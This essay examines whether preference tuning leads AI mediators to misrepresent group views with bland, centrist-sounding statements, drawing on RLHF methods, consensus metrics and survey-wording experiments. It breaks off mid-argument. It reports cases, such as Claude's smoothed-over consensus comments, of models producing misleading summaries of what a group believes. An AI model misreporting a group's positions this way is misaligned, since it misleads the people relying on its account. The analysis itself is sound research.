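# Does Preference Tuning Make AI Mediators Favor Centrist-Sounding Statements?

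## How preference tuning works and what AI mediators do

An AI mediator is software that takes in a group's opinions and writes statements the group can share, or steers a discussion toward such statements. Most AI mediators run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models partly on judgments about which of two answers is better, a method called preference tuning. People who make these judgments may like text that sounds balanced and careful. If they do, preference tuning could train a model to write that way, and a mediator built on the model might present moderate-sounding claims as a group's consensus whether or not the group agrees with them.

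Suppose five people disagree about the minimum wage. One wants a large rise at once, one wants a small rise, one would leave it alone, one would abolish it, and one would let each region set its own. Four of the five also say that small firms need a year's notice of any change. The mediator responds, "A balanced approach is needed." Nobody in the group wrote that, and probably nobody would object to it, but it omits the year's notice, the one concrete point that four of them share.

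Preference tuning might explain that sentence, but so might the newspaper editorials in the model's training text, an instruction to stay neutral on politics, or bad summarizing. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how developers build a language model.

### From text prediction to preference tuning

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of writing to predict what text comes next. The result, called a base model, makes a poor mediator. If it is given five opinions on the minimum wage, it may well write a sixth, because a list of opinions often continues with another opinion. It can produce angry or cautious text, depending on what the preceding text resembles.

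The next stage is instruction tuning. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes it as training on instructions paired with example answers, which show the model what a good response looks like. Somebody has to write or select those examples. If the example answers to political questions all follow the pattern "supporters argue this, critics argue that", the model learns to imitate it before anyone compares two answers for preference tuning.

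Preference tuning usually follows. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Relax* (2026), a paper on training software, credits OpenAI's InstructGPT with showing that RLHF was practical at scale. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. It learns to predict which answer a person would prefer, and it expresses the prediction as a score.
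4. The language model then goes through further training that makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that in the last step, developers typically add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty limits how much the scores can change the model's writing.

The choice in step 2 does not record why the rater made it. Suppose a rater sees two answers about the minimum wage. The first recommends a rise and gives one weak reason. The second lays out arguments on both sides and gets its facts right. The rater picks the second, but the reason could be its accuracy, tone or length. The reward model has to learn from thousands of other choices what the winning answers had in common. If balanced-sounding answers also tend to be the accurate ones, the reward model may end up scoring answers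 higher for sounding balanced.

Who labels the answers also matters. *Large Language Models* lists a narrow population of labelers among the limitations of the early RLHF work, along with training data almost entirely in English. The people who later use a mediator are mostly not the ones who labeled its training data. Labelers judge which answer is better, while participants in a discussion want to know whether the statement is something they and the others believe.

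Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the model's starting point. It generates no new answers during training, so everything it teaches about preferences comes from pairs already collected. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) classes DPO's reward as implicit. With RLHF, a researcher looking for a lean toward the middle can give the reward model two versions of a claim and compare the scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so the researcher has to study the pairs or the finished model.

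Because human feedback is expensive, researchers have also trained reward models on preferences supplied by other language models, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, has used a variant since 2023 in which a model judges answers against a list of written principles. If the judging model favors moderate wording, the model trained on its judgments could learn to favor it too, even if no human rater did.

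### What else goes into a released model

A tuned model of the kind the public uses has been through instruction training, preference tuning and usually several other things, so it is not simply a base model plus preference tuning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a field that grew out of RLHF into a much broader set of methods. In one, rejection sampling, the model writes several answers and developers train it further on the best. Another uses rewards from automatic checks, such as running code to see whether it passes its tests. These checks suit code and mathematics, but no comparable program can verify that five people agree with a sentence about the minimum wage.

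For politics, the most relevant addition is a written rule for how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching a set of written traits. One trait is answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". The reward follows a description the company chose in advance, and ordinary raters may or may not have preferred such answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives the same account of the training and adds that system prompts reinforce it. A system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, so it can change an answer without further training.

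Anthropic also has a longer document, called a constitution, that describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude. On political topics, Anthropic asks for balanced information and for neutral terms over loaded ones where possible. The company uses the constitution at several stages of training. When it published the current version in January 2026, Anthropic explained that Claude uses the constitution to generate some of the training data, including rankings of possible responses. A written rule can therefore enter training as a preference. This makes what raters liked harder to separate from what the company asked for, and an outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell which was responsible.

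OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation, and says no single method teaches all the behaviors in it. Objectivity is one of its defaults. On topics with competing political viewpoints, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to help users explore several perspectives instead of giving them a single answer.

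If a tuned model writes "a balanced approach is needed" more often than its base model does, something in the later training probably caused the difference. But this comparison can't establish whether the cause was the example answers, the raters, the written traits, or some mixture. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires comparing versions of the same model saved just before and just after that stage. Lambert's book comes with a library for comparing what models write at different stages of training, but it only helps where a developer has released the intermediate versions.

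*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that operators, the businesses and developers building on Claude, can turn off the default of providing balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example in a service that supplies one-sided material for debate practice. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. Two mediators running on the same model may therefore behave quite differently if their designers wrote different prompts.

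The companies wrote these defaults largely for a single user who asks a chatbot about abortion or taxes and should get a fair picture of the debate. A mediator has to represent the group's views instead. If all five people in the group want a large rise in the minimum wage, a faithful group statement calls for a large rise. A chatbot could reasonably add the employers' side for balance, but a mediator that did so would misrepresent the group.

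### Three jobs and three kinds of system

A mediator may have up to three jobs. It rates how widely the group shares a claim, such as whether most people accept a year's notice or only one does. It restates what people wrote as a group statement, which it offers as their common ground. And it steers live discussion by choosing the next question, suggesting gentler wording, or pointing to a possible agreement.

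The systems in use and under study divide these jobs differently. Group-statement writers, of which Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best known, take a short written opinion from each member of a small group and return a text for the members to accept or criticize. Summarizers of mass consultations condense contributions from hundreds or thousands of people into an overview of where they agree and differ. Chat facilitators take part in conversations as they happen, and some also manage the agenda and speaking order.

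*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for AI-assisted deliberation, covers all three kinds. One of its examples is Pol.is, a platform where participants vote on one another's comments and software groups people by their voting patterns. Counting those votes doesn't require a language model. A model becomes useful when the contributions are free text, and it then has to judge whether "give shops time to adapt" and "no changes before next spring" make the same claim.

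A lean toward the middle would look different in each job. When rating claims, the mediator would overestimate how many people accept a mild-sounding one, or underestimate support for a blunt one. When restating, it would turn "abolish it" into "consider reform". When steering, it might ask about possible compromises before anyone had finished explaining what they wanted. The jobs also overlap. A system that writes a group statement has to rate claims to decide which to include, even if it never shows the ratings.

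*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build an AI mediator, and preference tuning can shape both. The easier way is to prompt an ordinary chatbot to mediate. The mediator then inherits whatever the chatbot's raters liked and whatever its developer's rules require. The other way is to train a base model on data from group discussions, using participants' own ratings of group statements. This is still preference tuning, since the model learns to produce what people rate highly, but the raters are group members reacting to statements about their own opinions. Vague wording could do well in both cases, because a chatbot rater may find it thoughtful and a participant may find nothing in it to reject.

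### Why a lean toward the middle would matter

People can read a group statement as a proposal ("could you all live with this?") or as a report of what the group thinks. A bland proposal does limited harm, because the group can reject it and ask for something better. But a bland statement can mislead people who read it as a report. For example, the person who wants a large rise might read "a balanced approach is needed" and wrongly conclude that the other four have settled on something modest.

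In the setup that Tessler and colleagues discuss, group members send their opinions to the mediator and do not interact with each other directly. People may speak more freely when nobody in the room can judge them, but this also makes the mediator's text one of their few sources of information about each other. They may therefore have little to check the statement against besides their own views, and cannot easily tell whether it fits the group.

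Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have already stated from AI that generates new consensus statements. They consider the second riskier because it may replace deliberation, and they want methods that keep diverse views from collapsing into "false consensus". The distinction is useful, but I doubt that the first kind is safe, because a system that only selects from human comments can still consistently select the mild ones.

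A mediator's statement is harder to check when the group is larger. A person can compare a statement with five short opinions in a few minutes, but Tessler and colleagues point out that doing so with a thousand opinions is already a challenge. They also worry that training for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements with little substance. They suggest working in layers. For a thousand residents, the mediator would write one statement for each of 100 virtual tables of ten, combine those statements in ten clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. That makes 111 statements, with three rounds of writing between a resident's own words and the final text. A slight softening in each round would compound. Residents could catch some of it because they could inspect the statements at every level, but they would have to compare the final text with their own table's statement.

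## Sounding moderate, holding moderate positions and being widely agreed

"Moderate" can describe how a sentence sounds or what policy it supports, and people can easily assume from either that most others would agree. To keep these ideas separate, this section uses three terms. Moderate wording is language that signals balance, caution or compromise, whatever position it expresses. A moderate position is a policy position between those of the main opposing camps. Measured agreement is the share of a population or group that endorses a claim when asked. A reader can judge wording from the text alone, but judging a position requires knowing what the camps want. Measuring agreement requires a poll or a vote, such as a Swiss referendum.

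### Cautious radicals and blunt majorities

Someone who wants to abolish the minimum wage could write, "Over time, and after full consultation, there may be a case for moving away from a statutory minimum wage." The wording is gentle, but the policy is at one end of the debate. A position between the camps can also be put bluntly, as in "Raise it 3% and stop arguing."

Researchers already have ways to score wording separately from position. *Clash of Languages* (2026) counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats as hedging. Its scale runs from 1, for a direct argument with none of these, to 5, for a text so hedged that its position is hard to make out. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scores hedging and emphasis on common ground separately, each from 0 to 4. It doesn't count total capitulation as hedging, since a speaker can soften a claim without dropping it. The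 abolition sentence would score high on hedging and close to zero on common ground, and the reverse would be true of "we all want what's best for workers." Both kinds of wording are moderate, and a model could learn one without the other.

Most Democrats and most Republicans agree with the blunt claim that elected officials should not be allowed to trade individual stocks. According to YouGov's *Most Americans think congressional corruption is widespread* (2026), 76% of Americans oppose letting elected officials, including members of Congress, make such trades, including 80% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. Only 6% of Americans would allow it. Stettler's earlier *Americans on Stock Trading by Members of Congress* (2023) reported 86% support for a ban, with the two parties one point apart.

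Most Democrats and most Republicans want a flat prohibition, so it isn't a compromise between them, and it doesn't sound moderate either. A mediator that looked for a compromise might propose stricter disclosure rules and miss this agreement.

Something similar may have happened in a 2023 experiment with Claude. The nonprofit behind Pol.is gave Claude data from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and prompted it to write new comments likely to get consensus. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) lists Claude's six comments alongside the ten human comments with the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes. One of Claude's ends, "Compromise and understanding can go a long way." Claude's comments smooth over conflicts that appeared in popular human comments. Residents had voted 143 to 4 for a comment complaining that "too many developers who benefit financially are calling the shots",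 and 509 to 23 for making officials abstain on projects they have connections to.

Nobody voted on Claude's comments, so residents might have liked them just as much. Connor also points out that Claude worked from its own earlier summary, which mentioned topics such as traffic but didn't name any streets or internet companies. Poor summarizing could therefore explain the blandness even if preference tuning had no effect.

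### Why an average near the center can mislead

Positions are harder to score than wording because most scoring methods combine answers to many questions. Good Authority's *The real extremists are American voters not politicians* illustrates the problem with an imaginary uncle who wants the government to nationalize health care and to jail gay people. On a scale from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), his views score about −3 and 3, which average 0. His representative in Congress, a moderate Republican, is slightly right of center on both issues and averages about 1, so by this measure the uncle is more moderate than the representative.

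Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that researchers misread such scores, which measure how consistently a person's views fall on one side, not how moderate those views are. Other political scientists think many people are genuinely moderate. Fowler (2022), describing survey research on almost 300,000 people, reports that nearly three quarters of Americans have views that fit a single ideology, and that most of these people are moderate. The two sides disagree about how many mixed answers come from people like the uncle and how many from people with mild opinions.

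The same question arises for language models. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) placed 31 models on the same scales as three groups of Americans. They prompted each model to act as a member of Congress voting on bills, a Supreme Court justice deciding 59 cases, and a voter answering 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 people.

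Whether the models looked centrist depended on the comparison group, so calling a model centrist means little without naming that group. On the main partisan dimension in Congress, the models landed between the two parties. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually link to civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democratic legislators. Most models fell between the liberal and conservative justices. Compared with ordinary voters, though, the models looked much less moderate and were closest to self-described strong Democrats.

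The survey answers showed offsetting views when broken down by topic. Mistral Nemo, for example, gave strongly liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion, and strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. Grok's most conservative answers were on climate, and DeepSeek's were on government spending. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that many models have a small overall lean because their extreme views cancel out, much as they do for many voters.

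The study's topic scores are better evidence that models mix extreme positions from both sides than its overall measure of inconsistency is. That measure codes each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then takes the variance, which is 0 if all the answers fall on one side and 1 if they split evenly. The median voter scored about 0.8 and strong partisans averaged 0.6, with the typical model close to the strong partisans. But when every answer is +1 or −1, the variance is 1 minus the square of the average, so it only restates the average on a different scale. A person with mild opinions on all 46 questions still has to pick a side each time, and can end up with the same variance as someone who holds extreme opinions from both sides. The topic scores do add information, since they show answers leaning heavily one way on guns and the other way on health care. But "extreme"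 in these scores still means siding with one camp as reliably as its strong partisans do, and a yes-or-no answer can't show how drastic a policy the model would write if it were free to choose.

A model can also score near zero because its answers are unstable. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, collected 2,160 answers from each model to every policy statement, using paraphrases, negations and repeated sampling. In their scoring, a result close to zero means the model switches between agreeing and disagreeing. They also note that centrism is itself an ideology, so a model that reliably backs centrist policies has a political position, unlike one that keeps switching its answers.

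A mediator's position on the topic being discussed matters more than its average position across topics. A group discussing policing gets the model's lean on policing, and an opposite lean on health care doesn't offset it. Aldahoul and colleagues found that a model's lean on a topic can influence people's views. In an experiment with 1,500 people, those who discussed a policy question with a chatbot were about 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the chatbot, and 8 points more likely on policing.

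### How many people have to agree?

Which claim counts as more widely agreed can depend on how we measure agreement. Suppose a population has two opinion groups, one of 70 people and one of 30. Claim A has the support of 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one, or 69 people in total. Claim B has the support of 60% of each group, or 60 people in total. Claim A has more supporters overall, but only Claim B has majority support in both groups.

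Claim A wins a simple count, 69 to 60, but it describes common ground poorly if 24 of the 30 people in the smaller group reject it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) discusses three measures that take support across groups into account, and claim B wins on all of them.

| Measure | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Support among all 100 people | 0.69 | 0.60 |
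| Support in the less favorable group | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| One group's support multiplied by the other's | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Chance that one person from each group gives the same answer | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The same-answer measure counts shared rejection as much as shared support, so a claim that 90% of both groups reject scores 0.82, well above claim B. Dong and colleagues prefer to measure support in the less favorable group, which is high only when both groups endorse the claim.

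Pol.is scores a comment by multiplying its levels of support in each opinion group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the aim is to prevent a tyranny of the majority, so even one small group united against a comment can keep its score low. The score also depends on how the software divides participants into groups. Support of 60% in every group gives 0.36 with two groups but only 0.08 with five, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

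None of these measures captures whether people care about the claim. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) treats common ground as the region of an opinion space that wins the most approval, but adds that meaningful consensus also depends on how salient the issue is. "A balanced approach is needed" might win plenty of approval without addressing anything the group came to discuss. Connor describes the leader of a Dutch civic association who thinks consensus can only come from people discussing an issue in person. His association gave up on Pol.is after one trial, and he saw no substantive connection between the comments Pol.is grouped as consensus. Social choice theorists also have a stricter standard, the proportional veto core, which gives each subgroup blocking power in proportion to its size.

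These differences can make a model's answers hard to interpret. If researchers ask a model which claim is "more widely agreed" and it picks claim B, it might be favoring the claim that sounds like a compromise or using a different but sensible measure of agreement. To test the model fairly, researchers have to specify exactly what it should estimate, such as the percentage of all adults who would say yes.

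Dong and colleagues did not find that vague wording raises agreement, though they expected it to, because each side can read what it likes into a vague statement. They asked a varied set of raters whether a policy permits or prohibits particular cases, and treated more disagreement among the raters as more ambiguity in the policy. Across four Pol.is datasets, more ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support from the less favorable group. In data from the Habermas Machine experiments, ambiguity seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents. People who read more ambiguous statements chose "strongly agree" less often and "slightly agree" or a neutral answer more often, while the amount of disagreement hardly changed.

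That evidence is correlational, and language models simulated the raters. On the one set of policies where Dong and colleagues also recruited human raters, the simulated ambiguity scores correlated moderately with the human ones (rank correlation 0.48). Ambiguity also differs from moderate wording, since a cautious sentence can name an exact amount and date.

### The claim in six links

With these terms, the suspicion that preference tuning makes mediators favor centrist-sounding statements becomes a chain of six claims:

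1. The training signal favors moderate wording. Raters or reward models prefer a softly worded answer to a blunt one that is otherwise just as good.
2. Tuning passes this on, so the tuned model favors moderate wording more than the base model did.
3. The preference shows in rating. The model overestimates support for soft claims compared with blunt ones.
4. It shows in restating. The model makes people's opinions sound milder than they were.
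5. It survives in working mediators, despite their prompts and despite participants who can criticize or reject a draft.
6. It follows wording and not content. The same position gets different treatment depending on how it sounds.

Several steps in this explanation could be wrong, with different consequences. If raters don't prefer moderate wording, tuned models might still favor it, but the more likely causes would be example answers or a developer's written rules. A model could also estimate support accurately and still write bland statements, because judging statements and writing them are different tasks. And if a model favors centrist policies however they are phrased, it has a political lean that telling it to write more plainly wouldn't fix.

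### Testing wording with matched pairs

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from that of content by using a matched pair, which is two versions of one claim that differ only in wording. They poll people on both versions and ask a model to estimate the support for each. They have to poll both because people may agree more with the softer wording, in which case a model that estimates more support for it is right.

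The stock-trading poll contains such a pair. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked a random half of 1,520 adults whether officials should be "allowed" to buy and sell individual stocks, and the other half whether officials should be "banned" from doing so. In the first half, 76% opposed allowing it, and in the second, 71% supported a ban. Among Democrats the figures were 80% and 69%. The margin of error is 3.6 points for the full sample, which implies roughly 7 points for a difference between the halves, so the overall gap of 5 points could be chance. The gap among Democrats is larger, but it comes from fewer people and so has a wider margin of error.

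Softer wording can also do worse with readers. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants rated hedged versions of scientific conclusions as slightly less credible than plain ones. The study tested scientific conclusions rather than policy proposals, but its result is a good reason not to guess which version of a claim will poll better.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the test would work. Each number is either the percentage of people who agree or a model's estimate of that percentage.

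| | Blunt version | Soft version | Soft minus blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | 58 | 64 | 6 |
| Tuned model's estimate | 45 | 80 | 35 |
| Base model's estimate | 52 | 60 | 8 |

A model's wording bias is the gap between its two estimates minus the gap between the two poll results. For the tuned model that is 35 − 6 = 29 points, and for the base model it is 8 − 6 = 2 points. Tuning therefore accounts for 29 − 2 = 27 points of the tuned model's bias.

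The 27-point difference between the two models' biases can be calculated without a poll, because the true gap of 6 points cancels when one bias is subtracted from the other. But the poll is needed to tell whether those 27 points are a fault. If the soft version had polled at 93, the true gap would have been 35 points, which is what the tuned model estimated. Tuning would have changed the estimates by the same amount, but it would have removed a bias instead of adding one.

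Averaging the signed errors would hide the problem, because the tuned model's errors nearly cancel out. Its estimate is 13 points too low for the blunt version and 16 too high for the soft one, for an average error of only +1.5. The base model's estimates are too low by 6 and 4 points, for an average of −5. The tuned model therefore has the smaller average error, although both of its estimates are much further from the poll.

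Writing good pairs is probably the hardest part. "Abolish the minimum wage" and "consider abolishing the minimum wage" are not a matched pair, because a government could do the second just by discussing the idea. One check, borrowed from Dong and colleagues' work on ambiguity, is to ask people which concrete cases each version permits. If their answers differ between versions, the versions differ in content. Asking a language model whether two versions mean the same thing is riskier. Dong and colleagues built a set of policies in which how decisive a text sounded was a poor guide to how much raters would disagree about applying it. When language models rated the ambiguity of these policies directly, they ranked them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. The policies were designed to fool such ratings, but the same weakness would make a language model a poor judge in a test of wording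 bias.

The pairs also need to cover different positions, with soft and blunt versions of left-wing, right-wing and in-between proposals, and of claims that both camps support, like the stock-trading ban. The bias depends on wording if the tuned model overestimates support for the soft versions throughout, and on content if it overestimates support only for the in-between proposals, in both versions. One pair isn't enough, because a 2-point bias like the base model's would be too small to distinguish from sampling error in a poll the size of YouGov's.

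Base models continue text and may not answer a direct question, so researchers could give both models the opening of the same poll report and have them fill in the percentage. Otherwise, part of the difference between their answers might come from how the researchers asked.

Separating the effect of preference tuning from that of instruction tuning requires testing the model after each stage. Ceron and colleagues worked with OLMo 3, whose developers have released the base model, the version after instruction tuning and the version after preference tuning with DPO. Running the same pairs through all three would show how much of a 27-point difference appeared only with preference tuning.

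## What question-wording experiments show about people and models

The stock-trading poll, which asked half its sample about "allowing" trades and the other half about "banning" them, was a small split-ballot experiment. In such an experiment, pollsters divide a sample at random, so the groups should hold much the same views. They then ask each group a different version of a question and compare the answers. If the answers differ by more than sampling error, the wording caused the difference.

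Survey researchers have run question-wording experiments since at least the 1940s and have found that the way a question is worded can easily produce a middle answer. Mediators also work from people's answers, so they can misread them as pollsters do. More recently, computer scientists have asked language models similar questions to see whether the models react as people do.

A split-ballot experiment can show that two wordings give different results, but usually not which result is closer to the truth. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that researchers can sometimes check factual answers, for example by comparing the number of people who say they voted with the official returns. There is no such record of what people think about foreign aid.

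### Offering a middle option

In experiments that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported around 1980, interviewers asked Americans whether marijuana laws should be stricter or less strict, and whether the country gave too much or too little foreign aid. They offered only some respondents a middle option, such as keeping the laws as they were, but recorded a middle answer from anyone who volunteered one.

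Offering a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points, according to Kalton and Schuman's review. *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (Kalton, Roberts and Holt, 1980) reports six tests of the same kind, and the review puts their increases at 15 to 49 points. At the top of that range, about half the sample gave a neutral answer only because the interviewer offered one.

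Pollsters would worry less about offering a middle option if it drew the same proportion of people from each side. For example, if 60% favor a law, 40% oppose it, and a fifth of each group chooses the middle option, the split becomes 48% to 32%, which is the same ratio of supporters to opponents. Presser and Schuman found roughly this pattern, but Kalton and colleagues did not find it in two of their three experiments with three-point scales. In experiments published in 1987, George Bishop also found that a middle option could change the balance between the sides. He reported that merely mentioning a middle position in a question's introduction, without offering it as an answer, led more people to choose it.

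Some LLM judges, the language models that researchers use to compare texts, similarly turn neutral only when they can choose a tie. When people choose a middle answer only if it is offered, there are at least three possible explanations. Some may hold a view in the middle but have to pick a side when the question offers only two. Others may lean one way but find the middle answer easier, and some may have no opinion. All three produce the same totals in a split-ballot experiment, so we can't tell from the experiments alone which explanation is right.

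### What people mean by a middle answer

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2012), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, asked people what they meant when they chose a middle answer. In 2008, interviewers asked each of 3,113 people in Britain one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. Each question had a "neither/nor" answer in the middle, and people who chose it then said whether they had no real opinion, had an opinion right in the middle, or meant something else.

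People who said their opinion was right in the middle gave only 16% of the middle answers about the Commission, 13% of those about nanotechnology and 25% of those about modified food. Most of the rest had no opinion. Some people chose "neither of the above" and explained in their own words, often saying that they didn't know or lacked information. After coders sorted these replies, the share of middle answers from people with no opinion was 79%, 84% and 69%, respectively.

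312 of 1,029 people gave the middle answer about the Commission, so a newspaper could have reported that 30% of the public was neutral. After the follow-up, only 5% or 6% of the sample turned out to be neutral.

Sturgis and colleagues think these people chose the middle answer instead of saying "don't know" because they wanted to avoid looking ignorant. Among people without an opinion, those who chose the middle answer tended to report more interest in politics or science than those who admitted at once that they had no opinion, although for nanotechnology the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If laziness were the reason, the less interested people would be more likely to choose the middle. In a second survey, the researchers printed "don't know" on the answer card for half the sample, and that half chose the middle just as often as the other half.

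The researchers chose obscure topics to be sure of finding people without opinions, and they call these topics limiting cases. The wording of the middle option also matters. Someone who has never thought about modified food can truthfully say that they neither agree nor disagree, but they have less reason to choose "Keep the laws as they are," because that is a policy.

The pattern is similar but less extreme for a more familiar topic, unemployment benefits. *Scale mid points* (Martinsson, 2021) examined the reasons people gave for choosing the midpoint when asked about raising benefits. Just 35% gave only reasons that fit a middle position, namely mixed feelings or support for the current level. The figure was 46% when the question also offered "don't know". The extra option may have helped here, unlike in Britain, but more than half the people at the midpoint still gave some other reason,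 such as a lack of knowledge.

People without opinions sometimes take a position rather than go to the middle. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments that asked about two proposed laws hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of people took a position anyway, but 10% or fewer did when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer.

A middle answer can therefore mean a moderate view, mixed feelings, no opinion, or just that the form offered a middle option. Suppose 30 of 100 residents answer "neither agree nor disagree" when asked about a proposed bus lane. An AI mediator might write that many residents see merit on both sides. That would accurately describe people with mixed feelings, but not residents who have no opinion because they have never used the road. A human analyst could easily make the same mistake, so finding it in an AI mediator's report would be only weak evidence about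 the effects of preference tuning.

### One-sided questions and loaded terms

Pollsters can also change the result by mentioning only one side. Schuman and Presser asked some Americans whether the law should make households turn down their heating during a serious fuel shortage, and 38.3% said yes. Among others, whose question ended with "or do you oppose such a law", 29.4% supported it. *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) cites this as an early demonstration.

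A nine-point shift is larger than usual for such a small addition. Kalton and Schuman report that a token mention of the other side generally makes little difference, and that large shifts are more common when the question spells out a real alternative. But an alternative can also bring in new issues, and then people are no longer answering the same question. In two national surveys about whether the government was doing enough to protect citizens' rights, Shaeffer and colleagues found that stating the opposite view in full added nothing to a brief "is or is not". The share answering "doing enough" was 67.4% and 64.2% with the short version, and 66.5% and 63.6% with the long one.

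A mediator often shows a group one draft and asks whether they agree with it. Some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, a habit called acquiescence. To measure it, Schuman and Presser wrote two opposite statements. One was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the other was the reverse. If wording had no effect, as many people should agree with the first statement as disagree with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second. A group's endorsement of a draft may therefore partly reflect acquiescence, and asking members to choose between two drafts would better test what they want.

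The classic example of a loaded term is "welfare". In the 1985 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, 64.7% said the country was spending too little when the item was "assistance to the poor", but only 19.3% did when it was "welfare". *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) compared similar questions from several polling organizations going back to 1968 and found an average gap of 39 points. The gap was still there in 2014, when the figures were 62% and 19% (AP-NORC, 2020).

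Smith's analysis suggests that the two terms differ in meaning. He checked whether "welfare" was a code word for race and found that racial attitudes were about equally related to both versions. The versions differed more in how they related to views on taxes. In most of the surveys, people who opposed more welfare spending were more likely to call their taxes too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely to. Smith concludes that "welfare" brings waste and bureaucracy to mind. The two questions therefore wouldn't work as a matched pair, because they differ in more than tone.

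Changing one word doesn't always have this effect. In June 2024, YouGov showed half of about 1,100 Americans a set of questions about "government welfare" and the other half the same questions about "government assistance". It found no significant difference. Smith's friendlier version also named the poor, which may explain much of its effect.

"Assistance to the poor" is more sympathetic than "welfare" but no more hedged or cautious, and none of the other terms is moderate wording either. Still, the experiments show why a mediator's choice of nouns can affect a vote on its draft even if the draft contains no hedging.

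### Base models and tuned models in a survey

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated these experiments with language models. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's surveys of Americans and made 2,578 pairs of original and changed questions. Some changes are known to affect people's answers, such as adding "wouldn't you agree", reversing the order of the answers, or removing the middle option. Others were typos and scrambled letters, which people generally ignore. Nine models answered every question 50 times.

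The study tested models that are now old: three base models from Meta's Llama 2 family, the chat version of each, another tuned version of Llama 2 called Solar, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It is still useful because it compared base models with tuned versions of the same models, which many newer studies don't do.

No model reacted like people on all the tests. The tuned chat models generally reacted less than the base models to changes that sway people, especially changes to the wording itself, such as adding "wouldn't you agree". But they reacted more to typos. When a typo test significantly affected both models in a pair, it affected the chat model more in 23 of 29 cases, and the effects on chat models were 81% larger on average.

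The exception was the test that removed the middle option, where all but one of the RLHF models showed a larger effect than the Llama 2 base models. This could suggest that tuned models favor the middle, but that depends on what the test measures.

For a question about the size of the military, the middle option was to keep it about the same. The researchers removed that option and counted how many more answers went to the mild options on either side, "reduced somewhat" and "increased somewhat". This increase would be large for a model that often chose the middle option, if those answers moved to the mild ones. For example, if a model spread 50 answers evenly over all five options, each would get 10. With four options, each would get about 12.5, so the two mild options would gain 5 answers in total. If a model instead gave 30 middle answers and 10 to each mild option, and all 30 moved to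 the mild options, the gain would be 30.

A model could also show a larger effect without choosing the middle more often. Suppose two models each give 20 middle answers. When the middle option is removed, one model moves all 20 to the mild options, for a gain of 20 mild answers. The other spreads them evenly over the four remaining options, for a gain of 10. The first model shows a larger effect only because it picked the nearest substitute more reliably, as one might expect from a model trained to follow instructions. Counting the middle answers to the original five-option questions would better test whether tuning makes models favor the middle.

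The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the Llama 2 chat models had been through both instruction training and RLHF. Tjuatja and colleagues saw no clear effect from instruction training alone in Solar, but Solar's training data differed from that of the chat models.

### Do models just say "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected to that design's use of questions such as "wouldn't you agree", because it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement. He tested five tuned models with simpler wordings. A neutral version asked the model to choose between two labels for a legal text, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the model agreed that the text was valid, or whether it disagreed.

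Braun found no tendency for the models to agree. He concluded that in English they lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun's counts seem to fit a different conclusion better. A consistent model should endorse the first label equally often in every version. It endorses that label by saying "yes" when asked whether it agrees or "no" when asked whether it disagrees. The table, calculated from his counts, shows the percentage of 3,394 English answers that endorsed the first label.

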